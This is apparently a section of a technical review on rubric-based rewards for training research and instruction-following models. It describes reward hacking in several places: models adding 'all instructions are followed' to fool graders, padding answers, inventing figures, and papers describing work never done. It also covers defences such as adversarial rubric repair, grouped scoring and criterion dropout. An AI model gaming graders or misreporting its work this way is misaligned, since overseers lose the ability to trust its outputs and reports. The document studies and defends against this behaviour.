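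Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a weak guide to how well a reward will work in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this accuracy can mislead when the pairs differ from what the model writes during training. They also prove that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward, if the reward gives nearly the same score to all the answers the model is likely to produce. This might help explain why GPT-5's rubrics predicted experts' choices much better than the general rubric did, but the agent trained on them was hardly better.

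The risk is greater when the agent in training also writes the rubrics. Mei and colleagues tried this with a 30-billion-parameter model, using the model from each round to research and write the rubrics for the next. The first rounds went well, but after the third, about 20% of the rewards were close to 0 or 1, up from 5% a round earlier. In the fourth round, the average score on research benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down.

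Mei and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking that grew as each distorted model wrote the next set of rubrics. A simpler training failure may also have contributed, if all the scores were identical in more and more groups.

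## Changing the criteria and the scoring rule to resist exploitation

Developers can resist exploitation with simpler methods than DR Tulu's evolving rubrics. They can add a fixed criterion against a known shortcut, search the rubric for loopholes before training, change how the criteria are combined into a score, or vary which criteria count at each training step. Research groups have tested all four, but only on models that answer from memory, not on agents that search and write cited reports.

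### Adding a criterion against a known shortcut

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as listing five to eight hikes in order of duration with each trail name in a set format. A language model graded the answers against synthetic rubrics. In early training runs at Meta, Llama 4 Maverick started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which led the grader to give them undeservedly high rewards. The model in *OPD Before RL* later learned much the same shortcut.

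He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer, without oddities such as long self-evaluation. The other requires a complete answer whose last sentence isn't cut off. They report that the model tended to produce self-praise or overlong answers without these criteria, and that adding them solved the problem. They support this with examples but no counts.

The full method raised the model's average score on their own test, the percentage of answers that meet every criterion, from 51.4 to 58.1. But the method also included a grader they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, so the improvement can't be credited to the two criteria alone. Fine-tuning raised the grader's agreement with human labels from 0.515 to 0.728 (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect), and they found it harder to exploit than the ordinary model.

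The scoring rule also made these criteria unusually powerful. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so it lost the whole reward if the grader noticed self-praise. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria plus one against self-praise, all weighted equally. An honest answer meets eight of the ten, and a self-praising answer meets the same eight but convinces the grader that it meets the other two. Under a weighted sum, the honest answer scores 9/11 (0.82) and the self-praising one scores 10/11 (0.91), so self-praise still raises the score. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both score 0, so self-praise gains nothing.

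This fix adds almost no work, since the grader only has to check two more criteria per answer. But it works only against shortcuts that someone has already noticed.

### Looking for loopholes before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, try to find the shortcuts first. They have language models attack each rubric and repair it, over and over, before any training starts:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the flaw.
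2. The grader scores the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. The grader scores the flawed answer again. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes.

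The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average across nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair. Rubrics made with the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines criteria by comparing good answers, favoured it 74.0% of the time.

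It mattered that the attacker wrote a complete answer with a deliberate flaw. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one group of test questions, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

The group then trained three small models on 2,000 real user questions. These are their win rates against a reference model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, adjusted for length:

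| Rubrics in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Before repair | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 22.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| *RubricArmor* | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

The repaired rubrics gave the best results for every model, though by only half a point for Qwen3-4B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the gain does not come from longer answers. They also cite higher scores on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. That second argument is weak because, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised a model's ordinary HealthBench score but halved its score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on.

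The loop would suit the city council's bus rubric in that its attacker tries to write answers like Report B, which contains an invented cost. But the loop accepts a new criterion only if the grader can use it to fail the flawed answer. The advisers' penalty for unsupported figures would not qualify unless the grader had the sources. The repair model would do better to write the correct cost into the rubric, though it would have to recall that cost from its training.

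The same language model also serves as the attacker, the judge and the repairer. If it lacks the information to identify a claim as false, it may miss the flaw at every stage.

The repair happens once per question, before training. Most of the computation takes place in the first three rounds, and the repair stops early for more than half of the questions. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps revising the rubric during training, using stored diagnoses of how the model exploited earlier versions.

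### Stopping easy criteria from outweighing an important one

*RubricArmor* tests only for bad answers that get full marks. Training rewards an answer for scoring better than the rest of its group, even without full marks, so a model can make up for missing the most important criterion with points from easy ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames this kind of compensation for much of the damage in its medical experiment. Its remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria add up. Before training, a language model sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups, one for each stage of the task. In an urgent medical case, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, investigating further and deciding what care the patient needs. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

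$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if not. For a negative criterion, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer avoids the fault. One unmet criterion makes the product 0, so the whole group earns nothing.

Suppose the council mainly wants to know whether an electric bus could finish its longest route in winter. Here is an invented rubric with two invented reports:

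| Group | Criterion | Weight | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | States how much range a bus loses in the cold | 1 | met | met |
| Winter | States the length of the longest route | 1 | met | met |
| Winter | Concludes whether a bus could finish that route | 2 | not met | met |
| Cost | Gives the purchase price | 2 | met | met |
| Cost | Gives the running costs | 2 | met | met |
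| Depot | Describes the charging equipment | 1 | met | not met |
| Depot | Mentions the connection to the power grid | 1 | met | not met |
| Depot | Mentions retraining the mechanics | 1 | met | not met |
| | **Weighted sum** | | **9/11 = 0.82** | **8/11 = 0.73** |
| | **Grouped score** | | **7/11 = 0.64** | **8/11 = 0.73** |

Under the weighted sum, three easy points about the depot more than make up for the missing conclusion, so GRPO reinforces report C over report D. Grouping reverses the ranking because report C loses all 4 points for winter.

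Grouping also rewards an agent more for finishing a nearly complete part of the task than for meeting scattered criteria. In a weighted sum, going from never to always reaching the winter conclusion adds 2/11, or 0.18, to the average score. With grouping, the gain depends on how often the agent also meets the other two winter criteria. If it already meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, the gain is 4/11 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.29. If it meets each only 20% of the time, the gain is about 0.01.

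ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. A model can more easily offset a penalty in a weighted sum by earning points elsewhere. Adding an unnecessary, high-risk test to an answer barely changed the ordinary reward but cut the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points out of 100.

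To find out which of these changes helped, the experiment retrained Qwen3-4B on the same medical questions with different versions of the reward. The first four trained versions in this table use the original wording of the criteria:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Ordinary rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
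| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Each figure for a trained model averages three training runs. Reweighting the criteria to triple the weight of critical ones, ignore formatting and penalize needless tests did not help. Every version that stopped scoring each criterion separately did better, by 8.5 to 10.9 points on the physicians' criteria.

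Requiring every criterion in a group to hold seems to matter less. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did having the grader read the original checklist and give a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark needs no grouping or rewriting, so a developer could try it first.

He and colleagues found more support for a strict rule in their instruction-following experiment. Their all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the share of criteria met. An equal mixture of the two scored 55.7, although its reported category scores average only 52.8. Their test also counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

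An all-or-nothing rule becomes impractical for long rubrics. If a model meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten criteria in 11% of its answers, but all thirty in only 0.1%. Most questions then give GRPO no training signal, because every answer in the group scores 0. ProRubric with a single group had a milder form of this problem, with every answer receiving the same reward in about two thirds of its answer groups.

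None of the versions brought the model back to its starting score of 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. One reason is that the scoring rule still adds up the group scores, so a model can gain points by covering more groups. Report C earns 7 of 11 points without answering the council's main question. The ProRubric model's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether training had improved the model. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

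Results outside medicine were mixed. In science, changing how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria mattered more there. On ResearchQA, the test closest to research reports, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). The paper attributes this to breadth being a goal in itself on those questions. ResearchQA also averages separate scores for each criterion, which favours a model trained on a weighted sum.

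Grouping takes one round of language model calls before training and does not add to the cost of running the finished model. The paper did not measure how grouping changes the cost of grading during training.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

The other repairs leave the reward fixed once training starts, so a shortcut that works once keeps working. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues instead drop a random selection of the criteria at each training step. The share they drop is set in advance, and they always keep at least three criteria. They score all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria because GRPO could not compare them fairly otherwise.

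A model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because many rubrics reward good organization. With dropout, the summary earns points only when the organization criterion is kept.

But on average the shortcut earns as much reward as before. In the ankle rubric, the phrase "dependent rubor" normally earns 10 of 228 points. If dropout removes half the weight, the phrase earns 10 of 114 points in half of the steps, doubling its share, and nothing in the rest. The reward for the shortcut becomes less reliable. An answer that is better in many ways still scores well on most subsets of the criteria, while the score of an answer that relies on one criterion depends on whether that criterion is kept. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

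They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to separate test questions. Two measures compare the graders:

- **The gap** is the training grader's score minus the reference grader's score for the same answers.
- **The overclaim fraction** is the share of all criteria that the training grader marks as met and the reference grader rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues measure something narrower with their exploitation rate, which counts only newly gained credit.

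For example, after 600 steps without dropout, the training grader accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria and the reference grader accepted 48.7%. The training grader accepted 41.5% of criteria that the reference grader rejected (the overclaim fraction), and the reverse happened for 2.5%. With half of the criteria dropped in training, the training grader accepted almost the same share, 87.1%, but the overclaim fraction was lower, at 37.9%, so more of the credit was deserved.

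These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Later reference score | Gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
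| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

(The best score is the highest at any point in the 600 steps.)

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the run with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points between its peak near step 200 and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points better than the later average with dropout. But a developer needs a signal to know when to stop, such as occasional checks by a reference grader, which Yang, Guo and colleagues say costs about 20 times as much as the training grader.

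The medical gains may be due to chance. The team trained almost every setting only once, but it ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. The two runs had later reference scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the apparent benefit of 3.0 points disappeared in the repeat. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science at the larger model size are harder to attribute to chance.

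Dropping more criteria did not always help. On medical questions, the later reference score was highest with 50% dropout, but at 60% it fell to 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout. At that rate, the remaining criteria may cover too little of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most led to a score of 27.0, which is 1.2 points below the ordinary run. DR Tulu's filter favours the same kind of criteria, but such a small difference in a single run is weak evidence against it.

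Many RubricHub criteria repeat one another, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. Compared with ordinary dropout, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's later reference score by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

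Dropout is the easiest repair to add to an existing system because it requires a small change to the reward calculation and no extra calls to the grader.

### Which faults each repair can fix

The bus reports show how differently the repairs work:

| Repair | An invented cost that no criterion covers | A grader that accepts a half-met criterion | Easy criteria that outweigh an important one |
|---|---|---|---|
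| Added criterion | yes, if someone expects the fault and the grader can check it | no | no, under a weighted sum |
| *RubricArmor* | yes, if the attacker finds it and the grader can check it | partly, through clearer wording | no |
| ProRubric | only through a failure clause that the grader can check | no | partly |
| Dropout | no | partly | no |

Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so if none covers the source of report B's figures, no subset of the rubric will penalize the invented cost. Dropout can even weaken a rubric that does cover the source. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the advisers' penalty is missing in half of the training steps. In half of those, the charging criterion remains, so training reinforces report B over report A. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention that certain criteria could be exempt from dropout but did not test this. The advisers' penalty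 and the two criteria from *AdvancedIF* would be obvious candidates.

Grouping criteria may make grader error worse, because the grader has to give one verdict on several requirements at once. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often overlook an unmet requirement. *RubricArmor* instead has its repair model write criteria that each check a single thing. A developer who wanted to combine the two approaches could let the grader judge each criterion separately and leave the grouping to a program.

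Research agents would also create problems for these repairs that short answers do not. The medical rubrics in the dropout experiment had about 30 criteria each, while *DEEPRUBRIC* writes about seven. Dropping half of those would leave three or four, probably too few to cover a report. None of the repairs gives the grader the sources it needs to check citations. In the dropout experiment on ResearchQA, the reference grader accepted at most 0.8% of the criteria about citations in any run it examined, with or without dropout, because the models could cite only from memory.

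## How well report scores track human judgment

Almost all the gains in report writing described so far are increases in scores that a language model assigned using a rubric, and the agents had trained on much the same kind of score. Comparing these scores with human judgments helps show whether the reports improved or the agents learned to exploit the grader, but the kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount.

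A grader that makes fewer mistakes can still rank agents less accurately if its mistakes favor one of them. Suppose agent E meets 50% of the criteria and agent F meets 60%. A grader that gets a random fifth of its verdicts wrong would score them at 50% and 56% on average, which narrows the gap but still ranks F first. A second grader is accurate except that it accepts half-met criteria, and E has learned to half-meet a further 15%. This grader scores E at 65%, ahead of F, even though it misjudges only 15% of E's criteria.

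### Criteria that people wrote

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics written by people rather than synthetic ones. The rubrics contain 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, which range from business planning to history and consumer advice. The work took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 per request. One expert drafted the request and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds and knew the field, but were not necessarily specialists in it.

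The weights run from −5 to 5, and criteria with negative weights penalize faults such as false statements and irrelevant tangents. The score uses the same formula as DR Tulu's reward, including half marks.

Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine people on 303 reports by the deep research products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The three models scored 72 to 76 for agreement with people on yes-or-no verdicts, measured by macro-F1, the 0-to-100 measure that Mahmoud and colleagues used for their graders. Agreement fell to between 53 and 57 when half marks were allowed.

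Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the fall in agreement comes from simply having a third category, since random guessing scores about 50 with two balanced categories and about 33 with three. Yes-or-no grading still has higher agreement after allowing for this, but it does so by counting every half-met criterion as unmet, which decides the hardest cases in advance. The published scores nevertheless give half marks for these criteria.

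The wording of the criteria mattered too. These are the agreement figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro with yes-or-no verdicts:

| Wording of the criteria | Perplexity's reports | Google's reports | OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' wording, no examples | 69.6 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| Experts' wording, short examples | 72.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 50.8 | 56.4 | 52.8 |

Adding a few examples in brackets to the criteria raised agreement with human judgment by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, to not far above guessing. Sharma and colleagues infer that automated expansion can't replace expert curation.

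The result shows that this particular rewriting distorted the criteria, but not that graders handle every synthetic criterion badly. If the rewriting changed what a criterion required, even a perfect grader would disagree with people who had judged the original wording. A language model also wrote the repairs in *RubricArmor*, and those repairs made rubrics better at picking the better answer.

In November 2025, Google's product scored 67.7, OpenAI's 66.4 and Perplexity's 56.6. Longer reports from Google and OpenAI tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for well under a tenth of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues think most of this correlation reflects extra information, but they acknowledge that only an experiment that varies length while keeping content constant could rule out a preference for long reports.

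### How DeepResearch Bench and its successor keep score

DeepResearch Bench, which several of the training studies used, has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes its current scoring. A language model writes detailed criteria and weights for each task under four fixed headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. A grader then scores the agent's report and a reference report on the same task, and a program combines the two:

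$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the bus report gets 6 and the reference gets 8, the score is 42.9. Raising the report to 7 brings the score to only 46.7, and a score of 50 means the report and the reference got the same rating. Google's product wrote the references in April 2025, so reports are compared with one system's work from that time. Sharma and colleagues criticize this design because models supply both the criteria and the references, which leaves little human oversight.

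The benchmark also has a citation test, FACT, that checks whether each linked page supports the statement beside it. The score above, which most training studies report, does not include the FACT result.

DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria drawn from articles written by experts. A model extracted the criteria and people then revised them, with over 400 hours of expert review. They cover recall of information, analysis and presentation. A report passes a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and numbers must match explicitly. If a supporting sentence cites the blocked source article, the criterion scores −1, so an agent can't do well by finding the article and copying it.

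The second benchmark's criteria state what a report should say, like the assertive criteria in DR Tulu's rubrics, which makes it harder to exploit than the first. The expert review makes the criteria more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the grader applies them as an expert would. *ResearchRubrics* has more useful evidence on that question because people and models graded the same reports.

In September 2026, Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, compared its own system with three products on all three benchmarks:

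| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | *ResearchRubrics* | Citation criteria in *ResearchRubrics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 | 65.00 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 | 64.43 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 | 67.27 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 | 32.71 |

The best score on *ResearchRubrics* has risen by 12 points in less than a year, although the graders may differ between the two dates. All three benchmarks put LongCat first and Gemini last. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but every verdict came from a language model, and any bias the graders share would affect all three benchmarks. The last column shows that Claude's reports did best on the citation criteria, a strength hidden by their third place overall.

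DeepResearch Bench scores also depend on which model grades the reports. GPT-5.5 graded the reports in this table, while Gemini 2.5 Pro graded those from *DEEPRUBRIC* and from Lv and colleagues' agents, so the gap between 43.6 and 55.25 may partly reflect the change of grader as well as progress.

### When experts compared the results of training

Very few studies show experts what a model wrote before and after training on synthetic rubrics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did this for research plans. The task is similar to report writing but easier to grade. The model gets a research goal and proposes experiments in at most 750 words, without searching or citing.

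To build the rubrics, a language model read published papers, described the problem each one addressed, and listed features that a good plan would need. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, kept the ten best features for each rubric. The training grader was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model being trained. Grading was easier than writing because only the grader could see the rubric. The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient.

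Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts read each pair, and each comparison had 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours. This is how often they chose the trained model's plan:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
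| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 comparisons and lost 2. The experts also judged 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. This is the best evidence so far that training with synthetic rubrics can teach a model something people value. Goel and colleagues had limited plan length after plans grew much longer in early experiments. This strengthens the evidence, because the model could not win by writing more.

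On cost-efficiency (last row), the plans' scores from the model's own grader rose during training, while those from the reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. The experts agreed with Claude, so the reference grader had detected a real fault that the training grader rewarded.

On the rubric as a whole, both graders' scores rose at first. From about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's did not. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect the training grader wrongly rewarded. They therefore used the model from step 100, so the experts never saw the later plans. The 70% preference applies to a model whose training was stopped in time with the help of a stronger grader, and a developer who trusted the training reward would have kept a different model.

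Even a stronger grader only roughly matches human judgment. Goel and colleagues had a jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 make the same comparisons as the experts. Agreement between the jury's majority and the experts' majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both sides had split their votes evenly, that would mean they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Such a jury can detect an average improvement across a hundred plans but gives little evidence about any one of them.

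### Judging what is worth doing

Readers also want to know whether a report's recommendations are good, which a list of facts can't settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by having models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Unlike reports, proposals have no sources to check, and their value depends on work that nobody has done yet.

Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance.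 With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to biases that would also matter in grading reports. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the pairs written for different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same setup, it chose correctly on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. A grader with this bias might overrate a bus report that echoes the council's wording.

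The human labels have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models did better in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which measured results by running machine learning experiments that models and human experts had designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half of the experimental computing. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so this doesn't refute *TASTE*, but low agreement with people doesn't always mean poor judgment.

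A Carnegie Mellon University study looked at papers that are closer to long reports. According to Inc. Russia, nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and wrote up their results, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 papers. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality in about two thirds of cases. About 114 papers failed the check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. A rubric that covers only a paper's contents would have credited some of that work.

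### Four ways a gain can mislead

A test grader can repeat the training grader's mistakes. DR Tulu trained on scores from GPT-4.1-mini, and the same model grades ResearchQA in the comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues. If DR Tulu had learned to exploit a quirk of that grader, the quirk would also raise its ResearchQA score. A panel of graders helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of criteria, their majority is wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they are always wrong on the same criteria.

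Test criteria can also resemble the training criteria, even when no question appears in both. Goel and colleagues extracted their training and test rubrics with the same procedure and graded both with the same seven guidelines, so their human comparison is stronger evidence than their rubric scores. Meituan modelled some of its training rubrics on *ResearchRubrics*, with implicit requirements and negative conditions. When it replaced the previous LongCat model with the current one and kept the surrounding system, the score rose by 7.9 points on *ResearchRubrics*, 2.7 on DeepResearch Bench II and 1.7 on DeepResearch Bench. The three scales differ and the two LongCat models differ in many ways, so the larger gain on *ResearchRubrics* is only a reason to suspect that the resemblance helped. *DRBench Pro*, which derives its 44,102 criteria from trees of facts in Wikipedia, would similarly favour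 an agent trained on *DEEPRUBRIC*'s trees. A less similar test can expose a problem. For example, the DR Tulu agent trained without imitation earned a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks.

Papers often report error bars that leave out chance differences between training runs, which makes those differences easy to overlook. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 0.30 points on DeepResearch Bench, and Meituan's intervals cover variation among questions but not variation from repeated writing or grading. Goel and colleagues' margin of 5.3 points for the experts' 70% likewise describes one trained model. In the rubric dropout experiment, a benefit of 3.0 points disappeared when the team repeated the same training.

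Benchmark scores can rise while a model is reward hacking, so a higher score is not evidence of less hacking. In Goel and colleagues' work, the plans improved overall even as the model exploited the grader's failure to account for cost. When the team removed the penalty for straying from the original model, a smaller model's score rose from 23.3 to 29.7, and they ruled out noticeable reward hacking by inspecting the plans. Such inspection can catch padding but would not catch an invented figure. The CLAIMPROBE audit found that rubric scores can stay stable while reports misattribute claims.

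### A test that would avoid them

Suppose a developer wants to know whether evolving rubrics reduce hacking in a deep research agent. The following experiment would address all four problems:

1. Train five copies of one agent with fixed search-based rubrics and five with evolving ones. Keep the questions, training grader, citation reward and number of steps the same, and continue past the point where a stronger grader's scores stop rising.
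2. Have people write the test questions and criteria without seeing the training rubrics. Include criteria about false claims, padding and missing caveats.
3. Score reports from several checkpoints with the training grader and with graders from other model families. Give the latter the full text of the cited pages.
4. Count shortcuts directly, including invented sources, claims that the cited page doesn't support, passages copied word for word, and text irrelevant to the question.
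5. Edit some finished reports and grade them again. Deleting the section on winter range should lower the bus report's score, replacing its cost figure with an invented one should lower it too, and adding a page on the history of trams should not raise it. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark built from recurring requirements in experts' reports, uses controlled deletions in this way to check its measure of completeness.
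6. Have specialists compare early and late reports from the same runs, and late reports from the two kinds of run, without knowing which is which.

Evolving rubrics would pass if the agents trained on them took fewer shortcuts in most runs and their reports were about as useful to the specialists. Usefulness matters because an agent could avoid shortcuts by writing very little. The specialists shouldn't also have to spot invented facts unaided, which the experts in *DeepFact* did poorly.

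Five runs of each kind would still be too few to detect small effects. The two repeated runs in the dropout experiment ended 3.1 points apart. If research agents vary as much, the averages of two sets of five runs would need to differ by roughly 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. Evolving rubrics added only 0.9 points in DR Tulu's own comparison. Counting shortcuts may show differences more clearly, because the amount of copying or misattribution can change a great deal while the overall score barely changes.

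This would take a lot of compute and specialists' time, but not a prohibitive amount. Ten runs would take 7,500 GPU-hours if each needed 750, as *DEEPRUBRIC* did, though evolving rubrics and longer training would add to that. DR Tulu's one full run took about 27,000. If three specialists compared 100 pairs of reports at the pace of Goel and colleagues' study, each of the two comparisons in the last step would take 225 hours. The total of 450 hours is less than a fifth of the time people spent on *ResearchRubrics*.
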